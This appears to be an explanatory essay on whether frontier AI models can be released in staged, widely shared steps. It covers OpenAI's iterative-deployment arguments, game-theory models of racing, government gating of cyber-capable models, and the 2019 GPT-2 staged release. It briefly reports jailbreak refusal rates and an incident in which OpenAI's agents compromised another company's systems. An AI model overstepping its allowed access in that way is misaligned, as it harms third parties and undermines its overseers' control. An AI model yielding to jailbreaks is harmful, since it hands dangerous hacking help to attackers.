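# How competition and security concerns shape whether frontier AI can be released in staged, widely shared steps

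## What gradual, widely shared release means and why developers adopted it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable at the time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build these models, and each company mostly decides for itself who outside it can use a new model, when, and for what. OpenAI has long held that strong models should reach the public gradually and broadly, so that people can adapt and find faults while the stakes are low.

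Two pressures work against that plan. A company that holds a model back may lose customers to a rival that does not, and a model that can break into well-defended computer systems gives its developer and governments a reason to keep it from most people. Judging whether gradual, shared release can continue under these pressures requires looking at particular releases, but several key terms need defining first because people in the field use them loosely.

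### How a model reaches its users

A new model's first user is usually its developer. *Internal deployment* means a developer's use of a model for its own work, such as writing code or running experiments, whether or not outsiders have it too. Developers can require testing even before this step. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI required an alignment evaluation (a test of whether the model behaves as its makers intend) before any internal use of GPT-6 Astra, which it launched in September 2026.

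*Release* begins when anyone outside the developer gets access. In a *restricted release*, the developer gives access only to people or organisations it has chosen or vetted, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *General availability* means any paying or registered user can get the model without individual vetting. A developer can combine the two for a single model through a *trusted access* programme, which gives vetted users abilities that the developer blocks for everyone else.

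In all of these arrangements, the model stays on servers under the developer's control. People use it through a website or app, or connect their own software through an application programming interface (API), and the developer can watch the traffic, set limits and close accounts. That control helps the developer enforce *safeguards*, the measures that stop a released model from helping with dangerous tasks, such as training it to refuse and automatically filtering requests and answers. These measures sometimes fail. OpenAI tested its models with jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get round a model's refusals. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of those seeking forbidden hacking help, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. Filters have to catch the requests that the model fails to refuse.

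A developer that releases an *open-weight model* gives up that control, because anyone can download the trained parameters, or weights, and nobody can withdraw access later. Solaiman (2023), a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, points out in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* that downloading also makes it easier to weaken or disable safety controls. The paper describes six levels of release, from least to most open: fully closed, staged, hosted on the developer's own site, available through an API, downloadable, and fully open, where the developer also publishes the training data and code. As releases become more open, outsiders can study a system more thoroughly, but the developer can do less about misuse.

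Even if a developer keeps a model's weights secret, rivals with ordinary access can copy some of its abilities through *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Such copying affects *marginal risk*, the risk that a release adds to what people can already do with available tools. A new model that helps with hacking adds little risk if a downloadable model already gives the same help. Governments have begun to make such judgements themselves through *pre-release review*, in which they test a model before its wide release. Fortune (2026) reported an interview in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company made "many changes" to GPT-5.6 during weeks of discussion with US officials before releasing it to the public.

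### Steps and sharing are separate things

Companies tend to treat "gradual" and "widely shared" as one idea in their statements. Gradual release means release in small steps. In a *staged release*, the developer releases a single model in steps, adding users, publishing larger versions or lifting limits at each stage. OpenAI released the weights of the language model GPT-2 this way over nine months in 2019. According to the blog post *Staged release*, the term has since become vaguer because most frontier models now reach users only through an API. It can mean releasing a weaker version first, starting with a few users, or disabling certain functions at the beginning. In *iterative deployment*, the developer frequently releases new models so that the public encounters each level of ability in turn.

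Wide sharing concerns who gets access, in which countries, and to which abilities. A formal release determines only part of this. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes making a system available from making it accessible. Accessibility depends on money, hardware, technical skill, and factors such as whether the system handles the user's language. Anyone could download Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, but running it took at least $200,000 worth of graphics processors, even at reduced numerical precision. A closed model with a simple chat page may well be more widely shared.

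OpenAI released Astra in steps but did not plan to share it with everyone. It opened the model on September 3 to a limited set of organisations in a security programme, with most paying customers to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Aletihad's *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* (2026) adds that users on the free tier and the cheapest paid plan were to get no access, and that the most advanced hacking abilities went only to a small group of testers. The image generator Stable Diffusion, by contrast, became widely available in 2022 before its planned stages were complete. Its developer, Stability AI, started with a hosted version and meant to publish the weights later, but Solaiman recounts that somebody leaked them after 12 days. Anyone with suitable hardware could then run the whole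 model.

### OpenAI's case for iterative deployment

OpenAI argued for gradual release in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), which uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. The company wrote that planning in the abstract was very hard because most expert predictions about AI had been wrong so far. It thought it better to put weaker systems into use, see what went wrong and correct course than to have only one chance to get the most powerful system right. It also argued that gradual arrival would give people, policymakers and institutions time to understand the technology, adjust the economy and write regulation "while the stakes are relatively low". It expected broad access to bring more and better research, spread power, and let more people contribute ideas.

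Two years later OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) brought out the assumption underneath. Suppose AGI comes as a sudden break. Then the systems of today have little to teach, and the sensible course is to treat them with far more caution than their abilities seem to warrant. The company said that this was its approach when it held back GPT-2. Suppose instead that ability grows continuously. Then the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, and deployment "aids rather than opposes safety". (Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disputes the history: The Decoder reports Brundage's view that the GPT-2 release was already iterative in spirit.)

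By 2026 the emphasis had shifted towards who holds power. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) described two futures, one in which a small handful of companies control superintelligence and one in which people hold that power in a decentralised way. He gave the second as the reason for putting general AI "in the hands of as many people as possible". He also kept the older argument about time, writing that society has to "contend with each successive level of AI capability", understand it and integrate it before working out what to do next.

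These reasons do not all support the same policy. To find a model's faults, a developer needs enough users, and varied enough ones, but a restricted release can provide much of what it needs. Keeping power dispersed requires giving nearly everyone access, but not releasing in small steps. Helping society adapt requires both wide access and gradual change, since society cannot get used to something that most people have never used, or that changes again before they have adjusted. A company that cuts back access can therefore truthfully say that it is still learning from use, even as the other benefits shrink.

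OpenAI also included exceptions in the plan from the start. The 2023 document says the company would significantly change its approach to continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and harms shifted, for instance because deployment empowered malicious actors or sped up an unsafe race. According to the 2025 document, it might instead run a model only in constrained environments, limit it to trusted users, or release tools the AI has developed rather than the AI itself. In 2026 Altman said he could imagine periods of trading "some empowerment for more resilience". A restricted release is therefore consistent with OpenAI's stated plan, but a long series of them with no route to general availability would be hard to reconcile with what the plan says about dispersing power.

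### The objection that gradualism means going slower

The blogger Scott Alexander soon replied to the 2023 document in Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023). He argued that the document's reasoning does not support building AI at full speed. Someone who wanted society to adjust gradually would release one AI, wait until society had fully adapted and safety researchers had learned all they could from it, and only then release the next. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in late November 2022, helped Microsoft launch a Bing chatbot in February, and planned to announce GPT-4 within months. Nobody thought society had adapted to any of it. On this view, OpenAI was gradualist only in that it did not keep its research secret and then release everything at once.

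Alexander had not asked OpenAI for its answer, so he offered three guesses. Perhaps careful developers should keep their lead now and use it later, when dangerous systems arrive and extra time for research is worth more. Perhaps fast research now uses up the easy improvements in method, so that later progress depends on expensive, conspicuous computers and cannot come as a surprise. Or an early scare might prompt governments to act while there is still time. Alexander doubted all three. Leads had not lasted, since rivals had matched OpenAI's language models within months. Safety researchers said they already had enough work to do on existing systems. Each plan also relied on companies and governments behaving much better in the future than they were at the time.

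OpenAI has hardly responded to the objection.

OpenAI does not appear to have answered Alexander directly, but it has made partial concessions. The 2023 document had already granted that a slower takeoff is easier to make safe. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) left open whether the whole field should slow down as systems come close to improving themselves.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that in the summer of 2026 the company had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI cited signs that Astra might have critical hacking abilities and an incident in which its agents had compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The large run restarted on August 28. In September, Altman agreed with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that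 "we need to pace the frontier" (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). In October, however, Altman pushed back against Anthropic's call for slower development and argued that AI's benefits justify some risks (Revell, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks*).

On November 30, OpenAI made the proposal closest to Alexander's scheme. It proposed that developers should show sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold, and that there should be limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. Altman said the limits could rise as safety measures improve "and as human capabilities grow" (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, read the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there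 are no limits.

This answers about half of the objection. The summer pauses gave OpenAI useful time to secure its own training systems, but OpenAI did not wait for the public to absorb the previous model. A developer also cannot fix the problem by slowing only its releases. If training continues at the old speed, the models inside the company pull further ahead of the public ones, and the next release is a bigger jump. Long waits between small steps require slower development, much as Alexander said.

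### Five measures for comparing releases

Words like "careful" and "broad" fit almost any launch, so the comparison of cases from 2019 to late 2026 rests on five measures.

1. Days from first outside access to general availability. The count starts with the earliest outside use that the developer has disclosed. For a model that never becomes generally available, it has no end.
2. The number and kind of users admitted before general availability. Fifty security firms will find different faults from fifty thousand ordinary subscribers, and will gain a different sort of head start.
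3. Countries excluded, whether by the developer's choice or by a government's order. A model can be on general sale in one country and out of reach in the next.
4. Abilities held back. General availability can hide a good deal here. OpenAI measured some of Astra's hacking scores with trusted access switched on, so they do not describe the model that an ordinary subscriber gets.
5. The *internal-public gap*, meaning the difference in ability, or in time, between the best model in use inside a company and the best one the public can use.

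The internal-public gap is the hardest of these to measure because companies seldom say when they began using a model or how well their unreleased models perform. Often the best available figure is a lower bound based on dates a company mentions for other reasons. For example, OpenAI had concluded by August 7 that Astra might have critical hacking abilities and launched it on September 3, so the company had the model for at least 27 days before its first customers did.

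## The argument that competition and security make such release infeasible

Few sceptics of gradual, widely shared release deny that it would be a good thing. They doubt that companies and governments can keep it up, whatever they intend. The argument has five premises:

1. Rivals punish delay. A company that spends months on testing, or on a small first group of users, loses customers to one that does not.
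2. The newest models have dangerous abilities that are hard to separate from the useful ones.
3. Broad access lets competitors copy a model and lets attackers use it.
4. There is too little computing power to serve everyone who wants the best model.
5. Governments will step in to decide who gets access, and may then use access as leverage in other disputes.

### Leicht's forecast

Anton Leicht gives the fullest statement of this argument in *Cut Off* (2026). Leicht is a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace who writes about "middle powers", countries with money and industry but no frontier models of their own. In February 2026, Leicht and Ball told these countries in *The Race Worth Winning* that they could compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. That advice only works for countries that can buy access to frontier AI, and by May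 Leicht thought that many would soon be unable to.

Leicht was writing just after Anthropic had limited Claude Mythos Preview to chosen organisations and OpenAI had restricted a similar model. He took both decisions as early signs of three trends that strengthen one another: security worries, scarce computing power and US government control. Competition for customers plays a smaller part in his account. It matters mainly because of copying, since a developer cannot earn back its research costs if a rival distils the model within six months.

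He also predicted the order in which people would get a new model. US national security agencies would come first, and they might stall the release, fix their own defences or use the model against adversaries. Trusted defenders, mostly US firms with perhaps a few foreign ones, would come next, followed by companies that pass strict identity checks and satisfy US security officials. Ordinary consumers, start-ups and most foreign governments would wait a few months, and then mostly get the model inside limited products such as chatbots. They would get something like unlimited access only once the next generation had started through the same sequence.

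This is still staged release. What disappears is the sharing, as most of the world is always about one generation behind.

Leicht does not think this future is welcome or certain. His remedies include technical measures against distillation, and better defences against hacking and biological attack that would leave a dangerous model less to exploit. He also wants many more data centres, and better security at those outside the United States. Allied countries could offer American companies cheap energy for data centres in return for guaranteed access. A company that broke the deal would lose its power supply, and a US government that forced it to break the deal would face angry companies at home. As a last resort, middle powers would need some ability to build models themselves.

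Most of these remedies are slow. Leicht expects chips installed in 2026 to make access fairer in about three years, whereas the restrictions took effect within weeks. The last resort, a frontier model built jointly by middle powers, also looks weak. Leicht told Reed in an interview that June that it probably would not happen. *The Future's Not Set*, by guywj, discusses Judith Dada's alternative, in which allies bargain jointly with the things they control, such as Dutch chip-making machines and South Korean memory. The United States could defeat that plan by splitting off the allies one at a time, and the same tactic threatens a joint model.

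### Why a company might release before it wants to

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) provides a standard mathematical model of the idea that competition erodes caution. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between zero and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between zero (no precautions) and one (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams, so at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

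Suppose *n* teams are racing and none knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety level *s* by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *se* more than letting a rival win, so the team gains *εse*/*μ*. It also loses *ε*/*n* from the added risk of disaster in races it would have won anyway. The gain equals the loss at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), so teams choose that level, or total safety if the formula gives more than one.

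With *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, two teams each choose *s* = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance rises to 80%. With two teams and half the enmity, it falls to zero. Surprisingly, if both teams know both capabilities, the risk rises from one half to two thirds, because a leader that can see a rival close behind has reason to cut corners on safety.

When the model is applied to release, *s* can represent the time a company spends on testing and restricted access. The model fits release only loosely, because it describes a single race with one winner. AI companies launch new systems every few months, and a company that launches late loses some sales but not the whole contest. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, described the industry to Axios as one of "constant leapfrogging" (Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, 2026).

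A simpler game describes a single launch better. Two firms each have a new model and must choose whether to release it now or hold it back for more testing. The numbers below are invented, and each cell shows one firm's payoff.

| | Rival holds back | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Firm holds back | 95 | 70 |
| Firm releases | 120 | 90 |

If its rival holds back, a firm gets 120 by releasing and 95 by waiting. If its rival releases, it gets 90 by releasing and 70 by waiting. So both firms release and get 90 each, although each would have got 95 if both had waited. This happens whenever neither firm can rely on the other to wait, even if neither is reckless.

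Now suppose that an early release may be recalled, with probability *p*, because of a fault, an attack or a government order. A recall lowers the firm's payoff by 50, so the expected payoff from releasing falls by 50*p*. If the rival holds back, releasing is better than holding back only if 120 − 50*p* is more than 95, so *p* must be below 0.5. If the rival releases, 90 − 50*p* must be more than 70, so *p* must be below 0.4.

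When *p* is below 0.4, each firm releases regardless of what its rival does, and when *p* is above 0.5, each holds back regardless. Between those values, each firm does best by doing the opposite of its rival. At *p* = 0.45, a firm that releases alone expects 97.5, against 95 if it holds back. If its rival has already released, it expects 67.5 from releasing too and 70 from holding back. One cautious firm and one hasty firm can therefore face the same incentives, so an outsider who sees only one of them hold back cannot conclude that it cares more about safety.

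The recall cost includes only the firm's own losses. If a release does great harm to other people but never leads to a recall, a lawsuit or lost sales, that harm does not change the firms' choices. Governments can change those choices by making recalls more likely or more expensive. Security concerns can help preserve the gradual part of the plan if they lead governments to do this.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a related result for companies that can observe and respond to each other over time. Two firms choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, where 1 is the firms' top speed. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits. A firm's profit grows at rate *α* with its own ability and shrinks at rate *β* with its rival's. If a measure of the danger is below (1 − *g*)(*α*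 − *β*), firms that start level cannot sustain permanent restraint. If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, restraint is stable and both firms racing regardless no longer is. With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, these thresholds are 0.5 and 1.

Between the limits, both racing and restraint can last, because a disaster hits both firms and each can threaten to race if the other does. In the launch game, firms in the middle range do the opposite of each other, because a recall hurts only the firm that released and the firms choose only once. Whether firms race or hold back here depends on what each expects, so agreements and public statements that a rival can check can influence the outcome.

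Visibility also has opposite effects in the two models. In the 2013 model, Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing a rival's strength makes the race more dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh found that hiding it makes restraint harder, because a firm can build up a lead before the other notices and responds. The later model fits AI companies better, since they compete again with every generation of AI systems. But it models development speed, and a firm can develop fast and still release slowly.

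### What a few weeks of delay cost

These games take the cost of waiting as given. Dean Ball, who advised the Trump administration on AI and co-wrote *The Race Worth Winning*, explained the source of that cost in June 2026, in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes. Developers spend enormous sums on training a frontier model. They recover a significant part of the money in the few months after its broad release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink, so every week of delay shortens that period.

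For example, suppose that a model earns its best margins for 20 weeks, until a rival launches something better. If the developer starts selling three weeks late and the rival keeps to its date, the developer loses 15% of the period. (These figures are invented too. Ball gave none in the passage.)

A delay shortens a developer's lead only if its rivals' release dates stay the same. If every leading developer has to wait three weeks, each lead starts later but lasts as long. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz used this reasoning in *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, after the White House asked OpenAI to stagger that model's release. He thought the first few weeks of such a process would do little harm, because developers need some of that time anyway and many launches feel rushed. He estimated that American companies were about nine months ahead of Chinese ones, so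 a two-month process would leave them seven months ahead. He was much more worried about longer delays.

That is the main objection to the premise that companies lose ground to rivals when they delay. They do lose ground, but a short, shared delay may do them little harm. The harm depends on how far behind the companies that don't delay are, and estimates of the Chinese lag vary. Axios reported the same week that two security evaluations had found Chinese systems level with the best US models on cybersecurity. If that is right, US companies don't have a nine-month lead in cybersecurity, the field where governments most want delay.

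Ball's other point counts against Leicht's forecast. The companies building data centres assume that they can sell AI services to nearly the whole world. Ball wrote that nobody is building $100 billion data centres to serve whichever 100 companies the US government approves. A long restriction would therefore hurt investors, cloud companies and chip makers as well as one AI developer, and all of them have reason to fight it. The financial pressure that pushes a company to release too early also pushes it to release widely. The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky told Axios that the government's intervention was "hugely bearish" for investors.

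### Dangerous abilities, attackers and copying

Finding a flaw in a program is the first step in both repairing and exploiting it. A model that looks for flaws can therefore help attackers, but making it refuse would leave it of little use to defenders. According to the WIRED article *‘Dangerous’ AI Models Are Coming No Matter What*, Anthropic made the same point about hacking and biology when it launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

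*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) argues that giving everyone an AI model at once may still help attackers more than defenders. In the paper's model, an attacker has to find a flaw and build a working exploit. A defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and then wait for users to install it, a delay calibrated at about nine weeks. A better AI model speeds up most of these steps but not the installation, so the attacker is ready earlier and has more time to do damage while systems remain unpatched.

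Landolt and colleagues calculate that when attackers and defenders use the same model, improving it from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raises the attack frequency from 0.27 to 0.34 and leaves defenders hardly better off. If defenders get Mythos Preview 24 weeks before attackers do, the frequency falls back to 0.27. Withholding the model from both sides would give up that head start, so for attack and defence they recommend a staged release that starts with defenders and ends with everybody.

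This contradicts the claim that dangerous abilities rule out gradual release. But the figure of 24 weeks deserves little weight. Landolt and colleagues got the success rates by having one AI model, GPT-5.1, play a panel of five security experts. They also chose a cost of delay from the range in which the best head start is neither zero nor the maximum. When they varied the success rates at random, some head start was still best in 80% to 95% of trials, depending on the pair of models. Raising the cost of delay shortened the best head start.

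A larger difficulty is that the calculation assumes only one developer, so the attacker has to use the previous generation of models until the window closes. If a second company releases an equally good model in week six, the head start ends then, whatever the first company does.

Many security researchers expect something like that to happen. Bruce Schneier told WIRED that other models should match Mythos and Fable within months, with open-source models slightly later. He said smaller models could already match their performance with more sophisticated prompting. He thinks the danger comes from the general trend of the technology, and that restricting a single product does little about it. Chris Wysopal, co-founder of the security company Veracode, asked whether a given restriction reduces risk or mainly slows down people trying to make systems safer.

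This marginal-risk objection works well against a long restriction but less well against a short one, because the right defenders can use even a few months if they start at once. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, told WIRED in April that the world should prepare for these abilities to be broadly available in 6, 12 or 24 months. A company can accept that forecast and still hold a model back for three months.

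Another danger is distillation, which means copying a model by training another on its outputs. Leicht expects developers to respond with stricter identity checks and narrower default access. The best objection to his premise, which he reports himself, is that many employees of the leading developers think better monitoring and usage rules can deal with distillation. If they are right, a company could keep selling to nearly everyone and block only the accounts that collect outputs on a large scale.

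### Too few chips for everyone

Software companies want as many customers as they can find because another copy of a program costs almost nothing. Leicht argues that AI is different because every answer uses computing time on expensive chips, and a company short of chips can serve a new customer only by giving less to an existing one. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic was so short of chips that it looked for spare capacity in the data centres of its rival xAI. A foreign buyer cannot count on the size of its market to get access, and American firms may demand to be served first.

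There is some support for this premise. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Sevilla (2026), of the research group Epoch AI, estimated the world's capacity for running models and found that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that models process, appears to be growing much faster than supply.

The usual reply is that AI gets cheaper very fast. *The moat is moot* (Nicolas, 2026) cites estimates that the price of a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of 10 to 13 a year. A million tokens from a model as good as GPT-3 cost $60 in 2021 and $0.06 in 2024. Leicht accepts the trend but denies that it helps. Mythos-level ability may be very cheap in a year, but Mythos 2 will not be cheaper than Mythos was, and a bank under attack from the newest model needs the newest defence. Last year's model at a tenth of the price is probably good enough for a student writing essays. Scarce chips therefore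 matter most in contests such as hacking, where being second best is a serious disadvantage.

A better objection is that companies partly choose this scarcity, because they divide their chips between serving customers and developing the next model. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) illustrates the choice with two hypothetical company accounts. In one, research on new abilities takes 66% of the company's computing power. In the other, the company has slowed development, and research takes 20% while customers get 51%. Slower development could therefore free up chips for wider access, but no developer is known to have made that change, and the launch game suggests why one would hesitate to do it alone.

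New compute supply may also ease the shortage. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, studied Anthropic's expansion and concluded that a lack of money is unlikely to stop growth in the near term. A shortage, unlike a fear of misuse, gives a company no reason to turn away a particular kind of user. The company can raise prices or set limits while keeping the model generally available in name. People can then do less with the model, but a count of countries or subscribers will not show this.

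### Governments as gatekeepers

Li reports in *AI's new gatekeepers* that by July 2026 both the United States and China wanted a say in when frontier models were released and who could use them. The clearest case was the US order in June that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Brookings recounts, in a discussion of the risks of depending on foreign AI, that Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it could not check nationality in real time.

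Governments can sometimes influence a release without issuing an order. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* notes that a company could in theory ignore a White House request, but doing so would damage their relationship. Ball called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". In *What Should Be Done* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026), Ball complained that nobody, including officials, knew what a company had to do to get approval.

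Leicht also expects a US administration that controls access to trade it for other things, as the Trump administration has done with intelligence sharing and food standards. Zvi made a similar guess about the use of access as leverage within the US. The June order only partly supports Leicht's prediction. It showed that Washington could cut off the whole world's access in a day, but the stated reason was a jailbreak, and no one has shown that officials asked a foreign government for anything in return for lifting the order.

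According to the law firm Steptoe, the government lifted the order and Fable 5 was back worldwide in less than three weeks, on conditions that included Anthropic coordinating future launches with the government. In the meantime, more than 100 American and allied security experts had signed an open letter against the restrictions, as the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that limiting access would undercut the strategy of beating China through innovation.

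The premise that governments will intervene is sound, but it is doubtful that they will keep release restricted, because officials who worry about hackers want fewer users while those who worry about China's market share want more. A clear procedure with known tests and deadlines might even make gradual release easier, because it would delay all the American rivals at once. Zvi and several investors who spoke to Axios wanted clear rules of some kind and objected only to case-by-case approval.

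### Opposite pressures

Competition and security concerns obstruct staged, widely shared release in different ways, although they are usually presented as premises for a single conclusion. Competition tends to make developers release early, and a rushed launch skips the stages but still gives wide access. Security concerns tend to make release late and narrow, which leaves room for stages but gives up much of the sharing if the restrictions last a long time.

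A company in a hurry can save time by cutting back on testing. Outside evaluators complained in the summer of 2026 about short testing periods and limited access, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). One of them attributed this to testers' dependence on the companies' goodwill, so the complaints are consistent with a race between companies but don't prove that there is one.

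Competition can also lead a company to withhold its model from sale. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* argues that a developer with a long lead should sell access to its model at a high price, and one level with several rivals should sell products built on the model. A developer with a narrow lead may do best to keep the model to itself and build products that competitors cannot match. Altman rejected the idea that July, and withholding the model would also cost a company its income from API sales. Still, fierce competition could lead a company to use its model secretly and only internally, even without any security concern.

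Releasing models late widens the gap between internal and public models unless development slows too. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* warns that power then concentrates in the company with the better model. The post tentatively recommends delaying public release only if development and internal use are delayed too. It concedes that release helps rivals copy a model and speed up their own research, and calls this plausibly the biggest downside. Fudenberg and Koh's result about hidden abilities adds another concern about delay, because the longer a company keeps finished models hidden, the larger the lead it can build before its rival reacts, and the harder it is for either to trust the other to slow down.

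The two pressures could limit each other, because fear of a recall discourages companies from launching hastily and the need for revenue discourages them from restricting a model indefinitely. A stable middle exists if defenders need less time than rivals and investors allow. Zvi's "first few weeks" would be comfortable for nearly every company, but the 24 weeks in *The Oracle's Gambit* would use up most or all of the selling period that Ball describes. Whether gradual, shared release is feasible depends largely on where real cases fall between those two estimates, and on whether defenders need more time as models improve.

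### What would count as evidence

Anyone can make the argument fit every case by attributing early launches to competition and late launches to security. Each premise therefore has to imply a prediction that could turn out false. If competition determines release timing, companies should shorten their tests and restricted periods when a close rival has just launched. If security determines it, restricted periods should be longer for models that are better at hacking, whatever rivals do. If the length of restricted periods follows neither pattern, ordinary engineering delays may explain it.

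Leicht's forecast would gain support if restricted periods grew longer with each model generation and the same foreign customers were still waiting after the developer had fixed the stated security problem. If a government demanded a trade concession in return for access, that would confirm the part of the forecast with the least evidence so far. The strongest support for the race argument would be a company dropping a planned safety step and citing a competitor's launch as the reason. Companies rarely admit this, so the evidence will often have to come from dates and changes to their written rules.

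The best evidence against this argument would be a model with strong hacking abilities that went from a few defenders to ordinary subscribers in most countries within weeks, with no rise in serious attacks that investigators could trace to it. The race argument would be weaker if a developer kept its customers while it delayed a release and a rival went ahead, or if several developers kept to an agreed delay. Falling prices and looser limits on the newest models, not just last year's, would weaken the argument from scarce chips.

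One successful release would show that such release is not strictly infeasible, but it would be little evidence against the broader argument if the model was weak or its developer had no close rival. The most important cases are those where a company had both a dangerous model and a competitor close behind.

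## GPT-2 and GPT-4: staged release before and after the commercial race

OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, and chatbots became a big business in between. Because the same company made both models and explained itself at unusual length each time, the two cases give a rough before-and-after comparison of what competition does to a careful release. Neither is much of a guide to handling a model that can break into well-defended computers, because both models are now dated. By 2024 it cost about $20 to train a model as good as GPT-2, according to *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024), and current frontier models are far ahead of GPT-4.

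### GPT-2's four steps

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. The largest version could often continue an opening coherently for a page or more, although it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI withheld this version and released one about a twelfth of the size because it feared that people would use the larger model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate spam, phishing and abusive posts (*Better language models and their implications*, 2019).

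| Date in 2019 | Largest version OpenAI had published | What OpenAI reported at that step |
|---|---|---|
| February 14 | 124 million parameters | It feared misuse of the full model, and knew that others could reproduce it |
| May | 355 million | Many groups could already train something similar |
| August | 774 million | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2 |
| November 5 | 1.5 billion | The full model was barely more convincing than the August one, and there was no strong evidence of misuse |

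OpenAI's early posts give the sizes of the first three GPT-2 models as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters. The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) dates the last step of the release to 264 days after the announcement.

In February, OpenAI called its decision an experiment and promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months. It introduced the term "staged release" in May, when, according to MIT Technology Review, it revised its stance. It also began to share the two larger versions privately with research partners.

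Most of what OpenAI learned between steps came from those partners. By August, researchers at Cornell University had found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, against 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked some of the samples, as a propagandist would. The team then compared model sizes on a ten-point credibility scale. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The small gap between the last two made OpenAI more willing to publish the full model.

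A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies gave GPT-2 extra training on extremist texts and got it to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the text generated by the full model, but the company considered that rate too low to rely on the detector alone.

The public steps also let OpenAI watch for misuse of the model. In November OpenAI reported some talk of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no strong evidence that anyone had done it. This offers limited reassurance, because people who had downloaded GPT-2 could run it in private, and OpenAI admitted that it could not know about every threat. If OpenAI had found serious misuse of the August version, it could have cancelled the November release but could not have taken the August version back.

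### Students copy the model

In June 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had built his own 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* he wrote that it took around 200 hours and €600 to €800, plus a great deal of free computing time from Google. He planned to publish the model on July 1 unless someone convinced him not to.

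Buck Shlegeris, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, persuaded Leahy not to release his copy of GPT-2, which an hour's conversation with OpenAI staff had failed to do. His argument was mainly about future models. He said that someone would eventually build a truly dangerous one, and that researchers needed to be in the habit of respecting one another's safety concerns by then. Leahy's copy also turned out to be weaker than even the smallest model OpenAI had published. In *Addendum*, his evaluation of the copy, Leahy wrote that it might still save someone computing power in building a better one.

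Two master's students at Brown University, Gokaslan and Cohen, worked with colleagues on *OpenGPT-2*, a full-size copy of GPT-2 released in August, soon after OpenAI's third step. The students had never worked on language models before, and they used about $50,000 worth of computing. Their copy predicted text about as well as the original on most of the collections they tried. They argued that OpenAI's delay relied on the model being hard to replicate, which it wasn't, and that researchers needed large models to learn how to detect machine-written text. Because of their release, OpenAI's delay kept a full-size model from the public for about six months rather than nine.

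Established organisations were more patient than the students. Hugging Face and a joint team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington held back their own larger models. AI21 Labs, a start-up, published only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator, to match what was already public. As far as is known, none of them had promised OpenAI anything. OpenAI concluded in August that coordination was "difficult, but possible".

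Other groups released models larger than GPT-2 in autumn 2019, and by November a determined user could get elsewhere anything OpenAI was still withholding. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway to give the field a "test case" of a complete staged release, so the final step served more as practice than as a precaution.

### The dispute over whether OpenAI had been too careful

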